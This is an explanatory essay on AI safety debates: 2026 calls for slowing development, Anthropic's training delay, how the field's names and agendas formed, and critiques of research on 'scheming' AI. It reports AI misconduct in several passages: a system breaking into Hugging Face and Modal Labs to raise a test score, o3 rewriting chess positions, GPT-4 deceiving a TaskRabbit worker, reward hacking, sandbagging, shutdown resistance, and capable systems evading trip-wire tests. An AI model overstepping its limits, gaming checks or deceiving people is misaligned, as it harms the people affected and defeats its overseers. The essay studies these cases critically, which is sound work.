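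Events in 2026 gave a more obvious reason for alarm. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that by July an AI system trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs on its own initiative. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its own model training in response, and he suggested that companies might have to slow development while society adapted. Staff at the AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear reaction. MIRI's campaign may have made such language easier to use, but these people work with the models every day and had their own reasons to worry.

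### Stop alone, or stay in the race?

Once people inside the companies were calling for a slowdown, the dispute moved from what they should say to what they should do. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), published on 31 October, objects to the idea that a company or employee who sees the danger must simply stop and warn everyone, even if the AI race continues. Alexander calls this "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", or SURA. His first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a worldwide pause that might last decades. He says that most people in AI safety thought such a pause very unlikely until about 2023, but that ChatGPT made it more plausible and they were right to put more work into it.

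Plan C is his fallback. If the race cannot be stopped, the companies that take alignment seriously should agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the others lasts. With a six-month lead, they would spend six months on alignment research, helped by AI just short of superintelligence, and release their system at the last possible moment. He admits that the plan is dangerous, but he fears that people are now giving it up for a tiny increase in the chance of Plan A, or none.

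Vitalik Buterin (2026), the co-founder of Ethereum, answered in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Plan C amounts to ordinary racing. In his view, an openly nationalist technology entrepreneur and a thoughtful safety advocate both conclude that AI is dangerous, that their own side is good, and that their side should therefore get there first. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that a pause among all governments was his first choice and a pause among the most safety-minded companies his second. The reply shows that he and Buterin want different things, but a rival company or country can see only that somebody is building as fast as possible, not what they intend, and may speed up in response.

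The lead may also be too short to be useful. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) credits Anthropic with models that are plainly better behaved than OpenAI's and with probably improving some competitors' practices, but expects it to have less than a month's lead to use when the time comes. Whether a month of alignment research could be enough depends on how hard alignment is, and MIRI would say a month could not possibly be enough.

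In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes an alternative to stopping for good or racing. A leading company would stop capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody followed. It would lose some time but keep its people and income. Irving doubts Alexander's assumption that companies would find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others join, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous signs whether its rivals were pausing, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that pauses by itself can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects.

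Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, starts from a simpler rule, that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue. He also observes that he and Alexander both support a global pause, and that their practical differences are smaller than they look. They disagree most about the employee who expects the race to go on regardless. If that employee resigns, Alexander sees a safety-minded person giving up a useful position, while Mowshowitz expects the resignation to make other people take notice.

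### The six-week delay

Anthropic also faced outside pressure. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked the company for pursuing AI that can build its own successors. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first investment round, co-founded the institute.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz 2026) reports that he presented the announcement as a sequel to a September essay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026) reproduces the paragraph on the delay, in which he says that no incident prompted it. Anthropic wanted better security around the model and better alignment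 before the run began. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

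The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though it thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, and the improved methods will go into the model when training starts. The waiting periods postpone dangerous capabilities for longer because they slow the research itself. The table gives the group's median estimates, assuming that the waits apply throughout the coming period of rapid progress.

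| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so an agreement between them is probably necessary. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer is serious. It would resume research only if negotiations failed, and then slowly.

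Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who shares MIRI's view that development should stop, was much less impressed. After Amodei's September essay, he had imagined a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon and proposing to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changes the proposed speed to 85. If the dangerous stretch takes six more generations of Claude, a 14-day wait for each adds up to 12 weeks.

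Some readers on LessWrong were kinder to Anthropic. One pointed out under StanislavKrym's post that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which is a bigger sacrifice than the delay alone. The move resembles part of what Irving had asked for four weeks earlier, but Anthropic has not stopped its capabilities research.

The announcement also bears on Bensinger's charge in the spring that Anthropic muffles its warnings. In September, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they make AI more capable. He made this demand under his own name and in the essay's title, so it does well even on a test that weights statements by their prominence. He had also begun to ask the United States to seek coordination with China, an idea that Bensinger thought Amodei had for years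 done more than any other chief executive to dismiss. In support of the charge, both essays open with the diseases that AI may cure, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful companies can make the risks very small.

If Amodei is right about the Race to the Top, other companies should now come under pressure, including from new recruits, to delay their own training runs or adopt waiting periods. Anthropic's critics expect its competitors to use the six weeks to catch up.

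## How have these histories shaped safety research?

Nearly everyone in these disputes claims to want "safe" AI, but they mean different things by the word. Since 2001 researchers have renamed their subject several times, often to persuade people who had not taken it seriously. The names have affected who joins the field and which problems count as part of it. Friendships, funders and publishing habits may also affect what researchers study and how carefully they check their work, though this is harder to measure.

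### From "Friendly AI" to "AI safety"

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly" to mean benevolent. KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) contrasted Friendly AI with the hostile machines in *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. The name suited an institute that still hoped to build a superintelligence itself. In a passage quoted in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Yudkowsky expected the first self-improving AI to have nearly absolute physical power over the world, so the question was how much of that power a Friendly AI would choose to use.

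In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell described the problem in more academic terms. The Future of Humanity Institute reprinted his comment that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make very good decisions. A machine makes decisions by scoring possible outcomes, and its scoring formula might not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". Russell wanted AI researchers to aim for intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, rather than pure intelligence. *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, from CSER, the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded, includes his comparison with nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containment as part of their job. He was asking his colleagues to treat safety as part of doing AI research properly, which is easier to accept than a warning from outsiders.

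He called this work "value alignment" and suggested, in an essay on the website Edge, that machines could learn values by watching people. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that the owner values coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem* objected that people's values conflict, so no machine could be aligned with everyone's.

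MIRI soon adopted "alignment" but dropped "value". In the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, MIRI's Rob Bensinger recalls that Russell suggested "alignment" to MIRI in 2014. MIRI's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. Bensinger says MIRI didn't want people to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem. Another participant in the discussion asked Russell at an event, and Russell said he had not coined the name. He may have passed on the phrase without thinking he had invented it. Paul Christiano still preferred "AI control" for part of the problem in 2016, but later renamed his blog "AI Alignment". According to a chronology in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the term took off in 2018, when a newsletter and the Alignment Forum adopted it.

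Meanwhile "AI safety" had become the usual name for the wider field. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has long worried about extinction. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he thinks people who shared this worry adopted the name around 2015 to make their concern respectable, by grouping it with ordinary problems such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. The plan worked, but "AI safety" then no longer identified the people worried about extinction, so they popularised the term "existential safety". When Krueger joined the British government's AI safety institute, the other research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher.

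The meaning of "alignment" also changed. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could translate "apple" into French if a user first typed a list of other translated fruits, but it did not reliably follow instructions. Krueger writes in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that once alignment techniques had made such models follow instructions, his field's problems went from "dismissed as nonsense" to central almost overnight. Many researchers now use "alignment" to mean getting a language model to do what people want. A company can then call a model aligned because it seems well behaved, without knowing whether it would be safe to give the model more power. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* criticizes such work for mostly solving the problem of "building a product that people will pay for".

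One researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. In *Don't call it AI alignment*, Bensinger settles for "AGI existential safety" until somebody finds a better name. Krueger says the Trump administration and technology interests have linked "safety" with "wokeness", and that this led some people to switch to "AI security". The British institute also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025.

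### The cleaning robot

The best-known attempt to restate concern about AI risk in ordinary engineering terms is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote that people could discuss accidents without invoking "extreme scenarios" such as superintelligence, which tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

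| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision, because it earns rewards for seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone, because it can't keep asking people what is rubbish |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop |
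| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning materials in an office |

MIRI has described much the same danger as the first row. It warned that a system whose objectives don't fully capture people's real ones will probably have incentives that "catastrophically conflict with what we actually want" (quoted in Harding and Kirk-Giannini, *What Is AI Safety?*, 2025). Amodei and his colleagues explain the vase in a similar way. A robot rewarded only for cleaning has no incentive to protect anything else in the room. A paperclip maximizer likewise destroys humanity because its objective covers only paperclips.

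But the two descriptions suggest different research. MIRI's concerns a machine that nobody can build yet, so the natural response is theory. A student can simulate the robot in the other description, however. Amodei and colleagues propose giving a program a simple task, such as moving a block, in a space full of vases. The researcher would rearrange the vases each time and check whether the program learns to avoid them without being told to.

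Such a small case also shows why the obvious solutions fail. Suppose the designers penalise the robot for any difference between the room now and the room when it started. The robot then has a reason to stop people from changing anything. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but a robot carrying a heavy box may do damage by stopping suddenly. They could also penalise the robot for having too much influence. By one standard measure, however, a button that cuts off power to a million houses gives the robot only one bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or not.

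Amodei and his colleagues also cite the circuit that became a makeshift radio, which MIRI had used to argue for theory. They treat it as a case of reward hacking and ask for more realistic experiments. But they share some of MIRI's doubts about tests. They suggest planting weaknesses as "trip wires" to catch a cheating system, but warn that a very capable one might recognise the trap and do subtler harm elsewhere.

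"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" placed MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute under the heading "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as "more philosophical". This put some distance between the paper's proposals and the people who had raised the alarm, although Christiano, one of its six authors, had worked with MIRI. The paper gave machine-learning researchers a list of problems they could work on without having an opinion about extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit it with setting the field's early technical agenda. MIRI and Christiano still disagree, among other things, about how much researchers can learn about superintelligence from problems such as teaching a robot not to break vases.

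### What counts as AI safety?

Most people in the field would probably accept that AI safety research is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this the "Safety Conception" and argue that in practice the field often applies a narrower rule, the "Catastrophic Conception". The Alignment Forum, for example, says it exists mainly because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. The narrower rule treats work on bias, hate speech, misinformation, privacy, economic harm and environmental damage as marginal or excludes it from the field.

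Other people treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Under that definition, work on bias and privacy can count, but philosophical arguments about why an AI might seek power and proposals to license large models do not. Much of Carlsmith's work would therefore fall outside the field.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition partly because large and small harms often have the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text its developers trained it on. They also think the narrow definition rewards people for saying the right things. Two teams might run similar experiments on a current model, and only the team that connects its results to superintelligence would get credit for safety research. They want AI companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams, and funders to consider work that doesn't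 mention catastrophe.

One objection to the broad definition of AI safety is that it would take money away from preventing extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on extinction would still get priority if it reduced harm the most, though they suspect it would not. This is the weakest part of their argument, because nobody can compare research on hate speech with research on extinction without first estimating how likely extinction is. A funder who puts that chance at 20% and one who puts it at 0.01% could both accept the broad definition and still support completely different projects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also note that work on existing systems is easier to assess. A committee that judged all the work together might favour it for that reason alone.

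Their evidence about the narrow rule comes from how researchers and organisations describe themselves, and a count of published papers gives a different impression. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorted the risks they addressed into eight types. The most common was ordinary errors caused by noisy or unusual data. The rarest was "undesirable behavior", which includes MIRI's old problem of building a machine that accepts correction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh fear that defining the field by existential risk would exclude people who already do useful safety work, and might turn people who doubt that risk against safety measures in general.

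However, the search included words such as "robust" as well as "safe", so it was bound to find a lot of ordinary engineering. It also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and ended in November 2023. Both findings can be true, because computer scientists publish many kinds of safety research, while the organisations closest to effective altruism use the word "safety" more narrowly.

### The split with AI ethics

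AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination by hiring software, and many of them think the focus on extinction draws attention away from these harms. Snoswell argues in *What is 'AI alignment'?* (2023) that Silicon Valley's approach to safety overlooks bias, misuse and the exploitation of workers. On this view, money and talent go to speculative dangers while people already suffering, often members of marginalised groups, wait for help.

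Wang (2024) adds in *Contesting AI Safety* that talk of protecting "humanity" leaves out the question of whose safety comes first. At a British summit on AI safety in 2023, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfakes. The two ideas of safety can also lead to different laws. The White House's 2022 blueprint for AI rights counted protection from discrimination as part of safety, while a 2024 California bill focused on mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a model could meet either standard and fail the other.

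People who worry about extinction reply that it would harm every group and could never be reversed. Some engineers also find the ethicists' advice hard to use, because a call for "justice" doesn't tell them what to change in a model. This is a fair complaint about some proposals, but many remedies don't involve changing the model. Wang points to the European Union's restrictions on facial recognition and to stronger employment laws.

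In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connected only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

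This is good evidence of a divide, but some of Roytburg and Miller's other results are less striking than they look. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the two sides, which they take as a sign that contact depends on a small elite. With random labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration has little to do with the split between safety and ethics. Among authors with at least two papers, their sorting also put 51% in a mixed category, so many researchers use the vocabulary of both sides.

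The study can't show whether effective altruism caused the split. It did not record who funded the authors or whether they belonged to the movement, and it left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the research in MIRI's circle appears.

### Does closeness narrow the research?

An article in the news outlet Transformer argues that safety researchers have cut themselves off from useful criticism. The outlet's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is part of the network that the article criticises, and has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Many of the people involved share friends, homes and former employers. METR, which tests AI models, began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center and has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting a team, told Transformer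 that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

Publishing can be just as informal. Many researchers post results first on LessWrong. To join the Alignment Forum, they have to earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. In 2023 Krueger listed reasons safety researchers outside universities had given him for avoiding the usual conferences. Some said they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper or were too busy, and others said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Researchers who stay away for that last reason are unlikely to hear from outsiders who find mistakes in their work.

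People outside this community also cite preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) reports on the research that companies, academics and others cited in comments to regulators about AI. Preprints made up 41.9% of the 4,451 citations to research articles. After adjusting for comment length and for repeated comments by the same organisations, the researchers found no link between the type of commenter and the share of preprints.

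There is less evidence about how well safety researchers check one another. In a pilot study, Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie was the only judge and was also proposing a code of conduct meant to fix the problem. A paper announcing a new result can seldom cite a replication of it. Without a similar count for other AI papers, nobody can tell whether alignment research does worse.

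The claim that a few powerful people choose the field's topics rests on testimony. The usual example is mechanistic interpretability, which studies a neural network's internal parts to work out how it produces its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and blamed "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on interpretability, joked in 2024 that academics had joined in because there was free pizza, students needed advisors and funders needed grant recipients.

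Money and prestige probably attracted some people to interpretability. But the subject is also interesting, and a student can work on it with a small model and little computing power. To separate these explanations, somebody would have to compare the dates of grants with the dates when researchers moved into interpretability, both those who received such grants and those who didn't. If both groups moved at the same time, the grantmakers were probably not the main cause.

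Defenders of the field's habits have good reasons for some of them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. Peer review has problems too. So many overworked reviewers were giving papers to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, publicly condemned the practice. Universities also neglected the subject for years. Krueger says most academics considered it "very fringe", and Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Researchers who could not get a fair hearing had to create their own places to publish.

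This last reason has weakened as the subject has become popular in computer science departments. Applications to the MATS training programme rose about twentyfold in three years. Speed is still a good reason to post a result before peer review, but it doesn't explain why a study lacks a proper comparison group, since adding one may take only a few extra days.

### Scheming machines and signing apes

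*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, finds many such gaps in research on "scheming", where an AI secretly pursues aims its makers don't want. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe in a trailer and taught her 132 signs. When she saw a swan for the first time, she signed "water bird", and researchers were thrilled that she seemed to have invented a phrase. Another researcher, Herb Terrace, hoped his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. But when Terrace studied videos of Nim's lessons, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. One "sentence" of 16 signs was Nim asking for an orange over and over. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published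 his results.

Summerfield and colleagues think some AI researchers also rely too much on striking anecdotes. In one famous story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

Other studies may have an innocent explanation. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. They presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but the model could just have been following instructions. The scenario in an experiment can also make ordinary confusion look sinister. Suppose researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems at all costs and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working. To test whether it is resisting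 shutdown, they could tell it to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. If it wavers just as often, the contradictory instructions are the likely cause.

Some of the evidence is stronger. Summerfield and his colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 often cheated at chess, trying to rewrite the board position in 74% of games. They also praise the field for sharing its code and data. They don't rule out scheming, and they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

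They suspect that close ties among the researchers make the errors more likely. Most of the papers, they write, come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community that expects very powerful AI soon. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they discussed had been formally peer reviewed. But they don't count the shared authors or compare these papers with similar studies by outsiders, so this part of the argument is an informed impression.

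The ape research suggests that closeness among researchers was not the main cause of the mistake. The Gardners, Terrace and others ran separate projects with different animals and were still misled by hope. The person who found the mistake was also an enthusiast who had wanted the opposite result. Research on scheming may therefore benefit more from good controls than from researchers having a wider circle of friends.

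Events since 2025 have addressed part of the criticism. The AI system that broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs was trying to get a higher test score, not playing a role in a story written to tempt it. But that goal makes the break-ins better evidence that an AI will ignore limits to complete a task than that it has secret plans of its own.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

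Someone may believe that AI is dangerous because their friends do, or because a funder pays them to study the danger, but that doesn't show that the belief is false. Likewise, the academics who dismissed the subject weren't wrong just because they disliked its reputation.

AI Impacts, partly funded by Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Half of them gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some critics suggest that this funding influenced how AI Impacts framed its questions. The funding may well explain why AI Impacts asked about extinction at all, but we can't tell from the funding whether the answers are reliable.

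Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, made a stronger objection, which applies whatever the survey's funders believe. He declined to take part because respondents had to assume, for some questions, that somebody will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance of this, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it happens. The researcher's overall estimate for this danger is 5%, but they would answer 10% if told to assume that the machine will exist. Reporting 10% as the overall risk would double the researcher's actual estimate.

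Knowing who paid for a survey still helps readers see which mistakes to look for. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, noticed that AI Impacts had not recruited from the main conferences on AI ethics. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered the charge of bias by pointing out that she had written at length about the arguments against expecting extinction. Her essay is a reason to trust her good faith, but it doesn't show how the missing researchers would have answered. AI Impacts could find out by sending them the same questions.
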